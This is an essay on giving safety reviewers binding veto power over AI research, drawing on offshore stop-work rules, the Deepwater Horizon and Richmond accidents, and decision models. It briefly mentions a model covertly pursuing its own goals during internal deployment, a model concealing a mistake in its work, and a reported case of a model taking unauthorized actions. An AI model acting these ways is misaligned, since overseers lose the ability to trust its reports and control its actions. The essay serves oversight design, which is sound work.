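# Giving Safety Reviewers Binding Veto Power Inside AI Research Teams

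## What a binding veto is and when a reviewer would use it

A binding veto is the power to stop an activity until the veto's holder lifts the stop or a named body formally overrides it. Several fields use something similar. Oil and gas companies let any worker halt a task that looks unsafe, a right they call stop-work authority. Assembly workers at Toyota can pull the andon cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem in time. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it begins.

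AI companies leave comparable decisions mostly to their executives and research leaders. A paired review team would take some of that power from them. The company assigns this standing team of reviewers to one research team, but a separate line of managers directs, pays and promotes the reviewers. They follow the research as it develops, read its plans and logs, and run their own tests. At agreed points, they can stop the work without first persuading the researchers. Sometimes they impose only a hold, a temporary stop while they investigate a question. The researchers can seek an override, a decision by someone with higher authority to go ahead despite the stop.

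### Veto, advice, audit, vote, publication

A binding veto lets a safety reviewer stop an experiment even if the head of the research team wants to run it. Other kinds of reviewers lack this power. An adviser can warn the head that an experiment is dangerous, but the head can still run it. An auditor checks what the company did against a standard, usually afterward. A reviewer with one vote on a committee of seven can be outvoted. A reviewer with the right to publish can warn the public, but the company may not stop until weeks later, if it stops at all.

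*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Its plainest example is a rocket launch, where controllers ask every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket, even if the person who says it hasn't persuaded anyone else.

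A piece of arithmetic from weather forecasting shows how much the difference can be worth. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, consider warnings that people follow only some of the time. Let p be the probability of harm, C the cost of taking precautions, L the loss if harm comes and nobody has taken them, and q the probability that people act on a warning. Once a warning is out, the expected cost is

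qC + (1 − q)pL.

Suppose acting on a warning leads to a loss of C = 2, and ignoring it carries a 10% chance of a loss of L = 100. The expected loss is 2 if people always act on the warning, 6 if they act half the time, and 10 if they never act. When a reviewer can only advise, the probability q that people act on the warning is below 1. A binding veto raises q to 1, or close to 1 if overrides are rare.

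The same formula can also be used to argue against a veto. Suppose the chance of harm is only 1% and the reviewer raises the alarm anyway. Obeying the reviewer now brings an expected loss of 2, while ignoring the reviewer brings an expected loss of 1. A veto gives more weight to a reviewer's judgement, whether good or bad, so the case for it depends on how well reviewers judge and on what they stand to gain or lose by stopping the work.

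### Stop points in an AI project

A stop point is a moment at which work cannot continue without the reviewers' agreement. The earliest in an AI project is the start of an experiment, such as giving an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) access to the live internet. A refusal at this stage causes little disruption. Refusing to let a company train a large model is more disruptive, because pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, occupies a great many processors for weeks or months. Reviewers could act before pretraining starts or before the company scales it up. The last stop point is release to customers or the public.

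Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. This stage falls between training and release, and outsiders rarely see it. They expect the most capable systems to be used first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them, above all for AI research itself. A system that covertly pursued its own goals could gain access and resources there without any customer using it. A veto that applied only to release would come too late to prevent this, which is why Stix and colleagues want companies to test for such behaviour before internal use begins.

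Official and company documents already recognise most of these moments. According to *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to deciding whether to proceed with developing, selling and using a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. Many developers have also published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that particular model capabilities require before work continues. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of these frameworks by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes conditions for halting development among their shared features. A later version also lists conditions for halting deployment. In all these documents, the company makes the decision about its own models.

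Companies have also made such decisions. In November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also set a stop point for internal use by promising to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

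An earlier episode looked more like a hold. Anthropic had moved product engineers and pretraining researchers to security work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A hold needs conditions like these because without them, the people waiting cannot know what would end it, and repeated requests can wear down the people enforcing it.

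These stops were real and at least one was expensive, but the company chose to make them. The passage on the pretraining delay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) begins "We recently decided". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A binding veto would be such a requirement.

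### Three kinds of independence

Reviewers who answer to the people they review will find it hard to refuse them anything. The American space agency has a standard for this problem, which it applies to the checking of software on its most important missions. NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in its software engineering handbook, requires three kinds of independence:

- **Technical:** the reviewers took no part in developing the system.
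- **Managerial:** they work under a separate chain of command and choose for themselves what to examine, how, and on what schedule.
- **Financial:** someone outside the development organisation controls their budget.

In an AI company, the reviewers' budget has to include computing power. Reviewers who must borrow processors from the research team can run a test only when the team has processors to spare.

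A paired review team would only partly meet these requirements. NASA also excludes any reviewer that belongs to a company associated with the developer, and a team on the same payroll fails that test however the company arranges its reporting lines. The two chains of command meet at the chief executive or the board, who can reassign everyone below. Rosenbacke and colleagues say independence depends on who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension.

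Technical independence is hard to maintain when reviewers are paired with one research team. The pairing is meant to help them get to know the team's work well, but people who know a project well have often begun to help with it. If a reviewer suggests a fix in March, she is partly reviewing her own idea when she assesses the project in June.

Independence is also separate from veto power. NASA's independent checkers give evidence and conclusions to the people who decide. A company could have reviewers who meet every condition on the list but can't stop anything, or it could give full veto power to reviewers who depend on the research team for their next promotion.

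### When stopping is worth it

Suppose stopping a project costs C and prevents a harm H that would otherwise occur with probability p. Going ahead has an expected cost of pH. The company should therefore stop when pH is greater than C, or in other words when

p > C/H.

Forecasters know this as the cost-loss rule, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a user whose precautions cost a tenth of the loss they avert. That user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1, even though nothing will happen on most such days.

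Suppose that C = 2 and H = 100 for an AI project, so the company should stop at any risk above 2%. But a reviewer makes that decision, and she could face a research leader who stops speaking to her, a poor appraisal, or blame if something she approved goes wrong. Her self-interest follows a rule of the same form, but with different values of C and H.

| Who decides | Cost of stopping | Cost of a miss | Stops above |
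|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| A reviewer who mostly suffers for stopping | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| A reviewer who mostly suffers for a miss | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

If a hundred projects each carry a 10% risk, stopping them all costs the company 200, while letting them run costs about 1,000. A reviewer who is penalized mainly for stopping projects lets them run, because her expected penalty for a miss is 0.5 and her penalty for stopping is 1. About ten of her approvals are missed stops, meaning that she let through unsafe work. If each project carries a 1% risk instead, stopping them all costs 200 and averts a loss of about 100. A reviewer who fears blame still stops them all, and about 99 of these are false stops, meaning that the work was safe. Both reviewers have the same power, but the consequences they face for their decisions determine whether they underuse or overuse it.

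A reviewer's threshold depends only on the ratio between her two personal penalties, so the company doesn't have to make her losses as large as its own. If it protects the first reviewer from retaliation enough to reduce her penalty for stopping from 1 to 0.1, and leaves her penalty for a miss at 5, her threshold falls from 20% to 2%, the same as the company's.

Even a reviewer with perfectly aligned incentives will look bad if people just count how often she was right. Suppose she rightly stops a hundred projects, each with a 3% risk of causing harm. About 97 of them would have done no harm. The stops lose 200 and save 300, but a research leader who looks only at how things turned out will see someone who was wrong 97 times. People soon stop listening to an adviser with that record, but a veto holder keeps her power, at least on paper, and the company needs to plan for the false stops.

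The rule is harder to apply to AI research than to weather. Palmer and Richardson's forecasters can estimate p by running many versions of a forecast and counting how often the bad weather occurs. Nobody can do the equivalent for a model that does not exist yet, so the researchers may put the risk at 1% and the reviewers at 5%, on opposite sides of the threshold, with little data to settle the disagreement. If the reviewers must prove danger, this uncertainty favours going ahead, whereas a veto puts the burden of proof on the researchers.

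People can also disagree about H. If only 10 of the 100 units of harm would fall on the company and the rest on outsiders, a company that counts only its own harm will have a threshold for stopping of 20% rather than 2%. The calculation also assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If stopping would avert only half the expected harm, because a competitor would probably do the same thing a month later, the threshold doubles to 4%.

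C depends on when the reviewer stops the work. Refusing a training run before it starts might cost 2, while abandoning it halfway, with the processors paid for and customers waiting, might cost 20. The threshold then rises from 2% to 20%, though the danger is the same. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes contingent delegation, in which a subordinate may begin without approval and a superior may stop the work later. Under this arrangement, the superior stops the work only when the loss from carrying on is large, because reversal is expensive. NASA wants its software reviewers involved early, when corrections cost less. But the best evidence about an AI model comes late, once there is a model to test. One early stop point is therefore not enough, and a company that wants its reviewers to act on late evidence has to accept expensive late stops.

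### Formal and real authority

The threshold rule assumes that the reviewer knows something about p, but often she will not. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and they show how someone can have full formal authority but hardly any real authority.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, or none. At least one project would hurt the superior badly, and at first neither knows which is which. By spending effort, the superior has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because their interests overlap enough for his proposal to be better than a blind guess. If neither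 is informed, no project goes ahead.

Setting E = 0.1 and e = 0.9 gives a fair picture of busy reviewers and a research team that works on its project every day. The superior then has formal authority over all 100 of every 100 decisions but actually makes only 10. In 81 she approves what she is given, and in the other 9 nothing happens.

In the model, the superior keeps investigating until the extra effort outweighs the extra benefit. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project and α the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. The benefit of becoming informed is then (1 − αe)B. With e at 0.9, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that benefit from 0.55B to 0.19B. A reviewer who believes that the researchers want much the same as she does will therefore sensibly check less, which also makes her less likely to notice if she is wrong about them.

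Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior loses real control when they have too many subordinates to follow or must decide in a hurry. They remark that external members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. Safety reviewers who first hear of a model in the week of its release are in much the same position.

A veto without information is therefore a veto in name only, with one important exception. In the basic model, the uninformed superior has nothing to gain by refusing. But Aghion and Tirole add that if one of the projects under serious consideration would do her real harm, she can refuse everything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules that project out. This works only with "hard" information, meaning information the other side can verify. In an AI company, test results that the reviewers can reproduce are hard information,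 but a researcher's assurance that the model behaved well is not. The default therefore matters a great deal, because a rule that work waits until the reviewers agree gives the research team a reason to inform them, while a rule that work proceeds unless they object lets it go ahead when they know too little to object.

The model also suggests drawbacks to giving reviewers too much power. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. When his interests differ enough from his superior's, he also does better by withholding what he knows if the superior has authority, but by sharing it if he makes the final decision himself. Researchers may likewise speak more freely to an adviser than to someone who can stop their work. Reviewers with a veto therefore need a right of access to plans, logs and models, because researchers will volunteer less to them than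 to an adviser.

### Why a count of refusals settles little

An outsider who wants to know whether a veto works will ask how often reviewers have used it. Suppose two AI companies each have a review board that refuses 1 proposal in 100.

| | Board that deters bad proposals | Captured board |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that researchers drafted | 120 | 100 |
| Dropped, never submitted | 20 | 0 |
| Submitted | 100 | 100 |
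| Withdrawn after the board's questions | 6 | 0 |
| Redesigned, then approved | 25 | 0 |
| Refused | 1 | 1 |
| Approved as written | 68 | 99 |

Both companies have a refusal rate of 1%. At the company on the left, researchers know what the board will not accept and abandon 20 plans before showing them to anyone. They change or drop another 31 once the board starts asking questions. The single refusal went to a team that persisted despite signs that the board would object. At the company on the right, researchers submit every plan and nearly all pass unchanged. The single refusal there may have gone to a junior researcher with no allies on the board.

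More refusals would not settle the question. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the number of stops an ambiguous indicator, because frequent stops may result from vigilant supervision or from weak control earlier in the process. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was necessary. In the table, these are the withdrawals and redesigns, 31 versus none. They also ask for a stop that has been used or tested under independent observation, or a frank statement that neither has happened.

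These counts also have weaknesses. A board can inflate its count of redesigns by asking for new wording. The plans that researchers never submit are the hardest to count and probably the most informative. If researchers draft more plans than they submit, they may have given up the other plans or carried them out without asking. Someone has to compare the jobs that ran on the company's processors with the list of approvals to find out which.

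### How reviewers lose a veto they still hold

Capture means that reviewers come to judge by the interests of the people they review. It rarely requires bribery or even bad faith. Suppose a reviewer has sat beside a model team for two years, hopes to transfer into it, and receives the same bonus as its members when the model ships. Before a training run, she sees test results in which the current model concealed a mistake in its own work. In her first year she would have called a hold. Now the team leader tells her that the test is known to be flaky, and she believes him. She can still veto the run, but she needs stronger evidence to do so than she once did.

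Veto avoidance means splitting, relabelling, timing or moving a project so that the reviewers never get to judge it. Suppose a company requires review for any training run above 10,000 processor-hours. A team that needs 27,000 schedules three runs of 9,000, each continuing from the model saved at the end of the previous one. The team has broken no rule, and even strict reviewers have nothing to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues foresee the same result if a company writes the list of review triggers so that none ever applies, or moves the work to a jurisdiction that the supervision contract doesn't cover.

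Reviewers are sidelined when they keep their formal power but lose information, staff, computing resources, rank or their posts. Suppose a review team refuses a release and delays a product by a month. The company leaves the written veto policy unchanged but reorganises. The team shrinks from eight people to three, its head no longer attends the planning meeting, and access to training logs now requires a form that takes a week to process. When the three reviewers later receive 400 pages on a model the afternoon before its release, they approve it, although they could still refuse.

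## Oil and gas crews who may stop any unsafe job

Anyone on an oil platform in American federal waters may stop a job that could kill or seriously injure someone. This includes the newest deckhand and a catering contractor's cook, and they don't need anyone's agreement first. Oil companies adopted this stop-work authority before the regulator required it, and accidents and field studies since then give some idea of when people use it and when they hold back.

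### The American offshore rule

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling in the United States, issued the present rule in April 2013. The procedure takes up two short sections of the eCFR, the online edition of the country's federal regulations:

1. A worker sees an "imminent risk or danger" and tells people to stop, or declines to do her own part of the job.
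2. Everyone who receives that notice must comply immediately.
3. The person in charge of the job makes sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way.
4. The person who holds "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides whether the danger exists. Work may resume only if that person finds that it doesn't, or that it has passed.
5. The company records the decision to resume in writing as soon as practicable.

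"Imminent" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers any condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm, with no limit on how soon the harm must occur, so a badly cemented well would qualify hours before it blew out.

The company must give ultimate work authority to one named person at a time, and everyone on board must know who that is, including when the role passes to someone else. If a drilling rig is attached to a platform, one person holds the authority over both. In an emergency, the person with this authority may take whatever action he or she judges most effective.

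A deckhand's stop therefore binds everyone on the facility except one person, whom the company appoints. That person can restart the work without the deckhand's agreement, and neither section requires anyone to hear her reasons. The stop still counts as a binding veto, but the appointee, who is responsible for the delayed operation, can override it within minutes.

The protection for workers who stop a job is weaker than their authority to stop it. A company's procedures must grant that authority "without fear of reprisal", but neither section gives a worker who has lost her job a way to get it back. The regulator can cite a company whose safety programme falls short, fine it, or begin to disqualify it as an operator. The company must train every newcomer in the procedure, review it at every safety meeting and keep records of that training for two years, but neither section requires the company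 to count how often workers stop a job.

An accredited outside auditor examines each company's safety programme every three years. The audit's leader must have no affiliation with the company, although the other members may be its employees. Some results came out at a January 2018 workshop in Houston, where more than 100 specialists in drilling, safety and regulation discussed how offshore workers could have more say over safety. The National Academies' *Introduction and Themes of the Workshop* (2018) explains that money from BP's penalties for the Deepwater Horizon disaster funded the programme behind the meeting, and that the recommendations were those of individual speakers rather than a consensus. The National Academies' *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (2018) includes written comments from Stan Kaczmarek, who ran the regulator's section for these safety programmes. He wrote that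 most companies had taken steps to involve their workers, but that auditors sometimes found unsigned hazard analyses or employees without the training for their task. Such audits can establish that a worker has heard of her authority to stop a job, but not that she would use it with a drilling crew waiting.

### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

BP hired the Deepwater Horizon rig from the drilling contractor Transocean to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, the well blew out, the rig exploded and eleven people died. Federal rules did not yet require stop-work authority, but both companies' policies gave it to everyone on board.

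The crew was closing up the well so that another rig could return to it later, and had to test whether the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas. In this test, called a negative pressure test, the crew replaces some of the heavy drilling mud in the well with lighter seawater, so that the fluid pushes down with less force than the oil and gas push up. The crew then bleeds off the remaining pressure and watches the gauges. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows.

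At Macondo, the pressure in the drill pipe came back each time the crew bled it off, and it eventually reached 1,400 pounds per square inch. The presidential commission on the spill later took this as a clear sign that the well was leaking. The men on the rig discussed the reading at length, and one experienced Transocean supervisor put it down to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud higher up pressed on a rubber seal and squeezed the fluid beneath it. The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe into the same well, and saw no pressure and no flow for half an hour. Since both pipes led to the same space, the two readings should have matched. BP's supervisors accepted the second reading without a sound explanation for the first, and the crew went on replacing mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding down the oil and gas. The well blew out less than two hours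 later.

Anyone in those discussions could have stopped the job, but stop-work authority only helps if someone recognises the danger. Nobody used it, apparently because the people who understood the test had by the end accepted a harmless explanation.

In the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018), Don Holmstrom, a former regional director at the US Chemical Safety Board, gave one reason for the mistake. The board is an independent agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate. Holmstrom said that the rig's procedures often did not specify what counted as a failed test, and that workers had no part in deciding what to do about unexpected results. A written rule that pressure on either pipe meant failure would have made it much harder to attribute the pressure to the bladder effect.

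Transocean had also trained its crews to look for threats to what specialists call personal safety, such as falls, crushed fingers and missing gloves, rather than threats to process safety, such as leaks, blowouts and explosions. Holmstrom said that workers on the rig took part in safety mainly by filling in cards about how their colleagues carried out tasks, and that the company tracked how many cards they completed each day. On the day of the blowout, people on the rig were celebrating a record low injury rate. Workplace Fairness' *Deepwater Horizon* recounts that the Board's investigators found Transocean had not followed its own policy of involving the workforce in managing major risks.

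A second explanation is fear. In a review of the rig's safety culture that Lloyd's Register carried out for Transocean shortly before the accident, only 46.3% of participants felt they could report, without fear of reprisal, a risky situation they had caused. One worker said he had seen men fired after a colleague wrote a bad card about them. These answers are worrying, but the survey question was about admitting one's own mistake, such as dropping a tool. Someone who would hide a mistake like that might still speak up about a strange pressure reading, particularly if his own life depended on it.

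The Board could not settle how much fear had contributed to the blowout. It had recommended new protections for offshore workers, including a specific process for anyone punished for using stop-work authority to seek redress. ISHN's *Deepwater Horizon* reports that the Board's staff later gave seven reasons for withdrawing the recommendations, and that a public dispute followed over whether poor communication and fear of retaliation had caused the blowout. The events of that evening fit a failure to recognise the danger better than silence out of fear, since several men questioned the reading and then let themselves be persuaded. The protections may still be worth having for other accidents.

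The pressure test was already a stop point, but the people who decided whether the well had passed also had to finish it, and it was weeks behind schedule.

### The leak at Richmond

Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had the opposite problem. Everyone there knew about the danger, and the plant kept running.

Shortly before 4 p.m. on August 6, 2012, an operator found a leak in a pipe on the unit that distils crude oil. Corrosion had thinned the steel. No valve could isolate that stretch of pipe, so stopping the flow required shutting down the whole unit. Supervisors and the refinery's firefighters gathered at the leak. The unit kept running while workers put up scaffolding and stripped insulation off the pipe to find the source. At about 6:30 p.m. the pipe broke open. A cloud of hot vapour surrounded 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All of them escaped, one through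 the flames in firefighting gear.

About two and a half hours had passed since the operator found the leak. The refinery had a stop-work policy, but the Chemical Safety Board concluded that employees had been reluctant to use it, and described a culture in which units kept running despite hazardous leaks.

Cost was probably part of the reason. Shutting down a crude unit halts a large part of the refinery, whereas refusing to climb an unsafe ladder delays a job by an hour. Under the threshold rule for stopping, people should demand stronger evidence when the cost is high. At Richmond, though, people had evidence in the dripping pipe, and those standing beside it had the most reason to ask for a shutdown. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide from the union that represents many American refinery workers, lists other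 reasons workers hesitate to stop a job. Some believe the decision belongs to management. Others assume hazards are part of the job, or have reported problems before and seen nothing happen.

Managers can also discourage operators from stopping unsafe work. CCPS (2018), a process safety centre funded by chemical and oil companies, describes a high-risk plant with clear written procedures that let operators start an emergency shutdown without anyone's approval. Operators confirmed in interviews that they had received and understood the training. But management failed to support their authority, and its investigations undermined the shutdown process. An explosion then injured workers and damaged the plant. An operator who expects an inquiry into every shutdown has good reason to wait until she is certain that one is needed.

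California changed its rules after the release at the Richmond refinery, as Randy Sawyer, the county's chief hazardous materials officer, recounts in the National Academies' *Current Systems for Worker Responses to Unsafe Conditions, Worker Interventions, and Reporting* (2018). More than 15,000 people sought medical attention, and the governor set up a working group to prevent a repeat. Refinery employees in California, including those of contractors, may now refuse any task that could reasonably kill or seriously harm someone. They may also recommend that the operator in charge shut down part or all of a unit, which the operator may do without asking management.

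Under the California rule, an ordinary employee can veto her own task but can only give advice about the wider process, including a unit that might explode. The union's model procedure also lets an individual stop a job herself, but she can only recommend to a supervisor that an entire operation stop. One argument for this limit is that a badly executed shutdown of a refinery unit can itself be dangerous, so somebody has to understand the whole unit before closing it. But the limit leaves the largest hazards to a few people, who also face most of the pressure to keep producing.

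The records required by the California rule could help show whether such a veto works. According to the United Steelworkers, a refinery must record every shutdown, every worker's recommendation to shut down and every hazard a worker reports, along with the employer's response. Someone could then check what happened to units after managers rejected recommendations to shut them down. The offshore rule requires a document only when work resumes, so a warning that didn't stop work may go unrecorded.

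### Two studies of how crews decide

Researchers have rarely studied what happens when workers consider stopping a job. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They asked what led people to stop a job, what made stopping harder or easier, and how they did it. Their main conclusion was that stopping depends on procedures, equipment and other people's reactions as well as the individual's willingness.

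Participants mentioned fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, and doubts about whether colleagues would find them credible. Experience and job security made it easier to speak up. A formal policy also helped, because a worker could cite it as her reason for stopping instead of relying on her own judgement. This is modest but useful evidence that written authority to stop work helps, even if it isn't enough.

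Focus groups record what people remember and are willing to say in front of their colleagues. David Provan, one of the researchers, acknowledged this in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, where he noted that his team never watched anyone decide to stop. Participants probably also recall dramatic occasions more readily than ordinary ones.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is a later study by members of the same research circle at Griffith University in Australia. It draws on three months of fieldwork at a water utility, where the lead researcher rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, who fixed burst mains and leaking sewers. The dangers included traffic, power tools, pressurised water and asbestos pipes, but nothing on the scale of a blowout.

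These crews often stopped jobs. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half of the jobs the researcher observed. More than half of the days included at least one stop. A crew would look at a job, ring the dispatchers, explain what was needed and move on to the next one. Crews usually stopped because another crew had better equipment, the job needed more people, or the work would outlast the shift. Nobody asked the crew to justify its decision. New operators learned the trade partly by discussing with one another which jobs to hand back.

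Safety procedures led to very few of these stops. Crews filled in hazard checklists before their jobs and were supposed to cancel a job or get special permission if they could not meet a requirement. All but one crew said that at least one checklist that day contained items they considered impossible to satisfy. Some ticked those items anyway, some left them blank and some marked them with a cross, but they all then did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that stopping would waste time without making anything safer, because the next crew would have the same tools and the same checklist. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when an operator found that a leak lay inside a railway corridor and asked for a rail observer, who could make the job safer.

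The number of stops depends heavily on how a stop is defined. Havinga and colleagues counted every job that a crew considered leaving, or left, unfinished at the assigned time with its normal members. By this definition, a plumber who goes home at the end of a shift with a job unfinished has stopped work, but hasn't challenged anyone. Havinga accepted in the podcast that some decisions are harder, such as a pilot's refusal to take off with 300 passengers on board. The study shows how much easier it is to stop when the work can be handed to someone else or finished later, but it can't show that the same operators would shut down a refinery. Even these crews carried on when a job was urgent and no replacement was available, or when they had already dug a hole that would endanger the public if they left it.

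Havinga and colleagues therefore doubt that assertiveness training and stop-work policies are the best way to encourage stopping. They note that some airline training courses made people more willing to challenge a superior during exercises, but researchers have not found that the wider training programmes improved safety. They would rather give crews another way to complete the job. This advice fits small repairs well, but at Macondo there was no second crew with a better way to test the cement, and the alternative was to spend more time and money on a well that was already behind schedule.

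### What workers fear and what surveys can measure

In the Gulf of Mexico, few offshore workers belong to a union, and many work for contractors who may lose the next job. David Rempel, who chaired the committee behind the Houston workshop, said that workers there can worry about losing their jobs if they speak up. Ajay Shah of Chevron did not deny this, but he said in the National Academies' *Important Messages and Potential Next Steps* (2018) that the evidence is biased, because people pass around stories about workers who lost their jobs after stopping work, while nobody talks about those who kept theirs. He also conceded that believing they could be fired may be enough to keep people from acting. Even a company that has always protected its workers could have silent crews if they had heard about a firing somewhere else.

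Shah thought that workers stop jobs much more readily for personal safety than for process safety. Missing gloves are easy to see and break a clear rule, but a worker who suspects that something is wrong with a well may have only a gut feeling. A success story from the same workshop supports this. Chris Connor, who managed an offshore rig, recalled in the National Academies' *Lessons from Offshore Operations in Other Regions* (2018) how a deck worker stopped him and a visiting vice president to ask why they were not wearing gloves. Challenging a vice president took some courage, but the worker needed little evidence, and the stop took perhaps a minute.

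Several speakers described how managers can make it easier for workers to speak up. Shell had a programme that rewarded workers for stopping unsafe jobs. David Walker of Halliburton, an oil services company, said that managers should train themselves to thank a worker who stops a job, even if the worker was wrong, because one careless remark can destroy trust for months or years. He had worked with four organisations that celebrated stops that cost them millions of dollars. Walker did not say how many of those stops had prevented an accident, and companies may be more willing to discuss the expensive stops they celebrated than the ones they resented.

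Britain took a more formal approach. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, a regulation gave offshore workers the right to elect safety representatives. An industry group formed in 2009 later surveyed the workforce and found that workers considered the representatives and safety committees critical to their involvement in safety. The survey also confirmed that companies applied the regulation unevenly, and the regulator responded with a dedicated inspection programme. Steve Rae, who described these changes in Houston, said there was still concern that serving as a representative could hurt a worker's career.

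An industry group ran the British survey, and the rig's owner paid for the one on the Deepwater Horizon, so neither came from a disinterested party. A union campaigning for stronger rights would have the opposite interest. Respondents may also give the approved answer if they suspect their employer will see it, and a survey of current employees misses anyone who lost their position after stopping a job.

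Better sampling would solve only part of the problem. If 90% of a crew say they would stop an unsafe job, they may be picturing a missing guardrail, and nobody knows what they would do about an ambiguous gauge. Surveys of this kind measure confidence. They do not measure how many dangerous jobs went ahead, how many stops were false alarms, or whether confident crews have fewer explosions than nervous ones. Rhona Flin, a professor of industrial psychology, suggested at the workshop that the industry use interviews or confidential surveys to find out whether workers feel they have the authority to stop a job. That would be a sensible start, but it would need matching records of actual stops, which companies are reluctant to share. Chris Beckett, a former head of a drilling company, said that each rig produces hundreds of report cards a month and that fear of lawsuits keeps them inside the company.

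### The blame objection and the union's reply

A policy that lets every worker stop an unsafe job is meant to protect workers, but an employer can use it against them after an accident by asking why nobody stopped the job. Havinga and colleagues observe that companies often have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which turns the right into a duty and lets the company hold them accountable later. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whom the United Steelworkers quote, argues that many companies require operators to intervene when something goes wrong without telling them under what conditions or giving them the information to decide. In her view, such policies help to place blame after an accident but do little to improve safety.

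The union accepts the objection but still wants to keep the authority. Its guide tells local branches to reject any text that describes stopping as an obligation, because under American law the employer has the duty to provide a safe workplace. The federal offshore rule, by contrast, gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority" to stop. Connor also told the workshop that stop-work authority should be called an obligation, because people notice something wrong and then talk themselves out of acting on it. A duty might well push some of them to speak, but it also makes each of them answerable for hazards caused by the company's design, staffing or poor maintenance. That could be unfair to workers like the deckhand at Macondo who had never seen the pressure readings, but had the same formal duty to stop as the supervisors who misread them.

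The guide grew out of a procedure that Gerard Borne, a local union member, helped develop with managers at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana. The union dedicated the guide to him. The guide's model text is an agreement that another branch reached with the Delaware City refinery in 2021.

Under the Delaware City agreement, an employee who believes in good faith that a job is unsafe stops it and tells her supervisor and her union steward. The supervisor assesses the job with her and may bring in higher managers and the union's safety representatives. If they cannot settle the matter, the department manager and the president of the local union examine it and report to the refinery manager. The company enters each case in an electronic system, and a joint committee reviews the cases periodically. Everyone receives training in the process once a year.

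The agreement also forbids retaliation and guarantees that no employee affected by a refusal loses pay, seniority or benefits, even if the danger turns out not to exist. A worker can therefore stop a job without costing her colleagues a day's wages, which removes a source of pressure that protecting only her own job would not.

The union's general model goes further and calls for an explicit ban on blaming workers who did not use the process. If one worker refuses a job, management also may not assign it to someone else until the employee, the union and the employer are all satisfied, so that the refusal does not just pass the danger to another worker.

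The agreements that the guide quotes differ most in who can end a stop.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether work resumes |
|---|---|
| Federal offshore rule | The person with ultimate work authority on the facility |
| Delaware City refinery | Management, after assessment with the union |
| Chevron Phillips Chemical | The affected personnel, by consensus |
| Cleveland-Cliffs steelworks | An outside arbitrator, if company and union disagree |

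The Cleveland-Cliffs agreement provides the strongest protection against a quick override. If the company denies that the condition is unsafe, the union can take the dispute straight to an arbitrator, and the worker stays off the job until the arbitrator rules. If the arbitrator finds a danger, the company must correct it before she returns and must make up any lost earnings. Under a consensus rule, one person could cause a deadlock by refusing to give way, so the union's model pairs consensus with immediate arbitration.

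The reply is persuasive as a design, but there is little evidence that it works. The union wrote the guide to win such clauses in negotiations, and concedes that few studies of stop-work programmes exist in the United States. The guide does not compare accidents, stops or dismissals before and after a branch signed an agreement. The union also calls stop-work authority a backstop for when better measures have failed. A company that relies on its workers to catch every corroded pipe has usually passed up earlier, cheaper chances to replace it.

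### Stopping one's own job

An oil crew member who stops a job is usually working on that job. A paired review team would stop other people's work, so its members would have different knowledge of the work and face different consequences for stopping it.

Crew members have an advantage in knowledge because they handle the equipment, hear odd noises and are there when a reading changes. Havinga and colleagues attributed the power of the repair crews they studied largely to this advantage, since dispatchers could not see the hole in the road and had to take the crew's word for it. A reviewer who depends on a research team's reports is in the same position as the dispatchers.

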